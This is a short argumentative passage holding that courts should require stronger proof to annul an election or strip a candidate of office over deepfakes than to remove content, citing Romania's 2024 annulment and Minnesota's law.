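Courts should demand much stronger proof to annul an election than to remove a piece of content. When Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled the 2024 presidential election after the first round, citing irregularities that included manipulation on social media, millions of valid votes no longer counted. A losing party would also have an incentive to claim that one deepfake had decided the result, and nobody can reliably measure how many votes a single video changed. Penalties that undo a result for one person also need much stronger proof than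 a removal. Minnesota's law can take a nomination or an elected office away from a candidate who breaks it, and that decision deserves a full trial, however long it takes.
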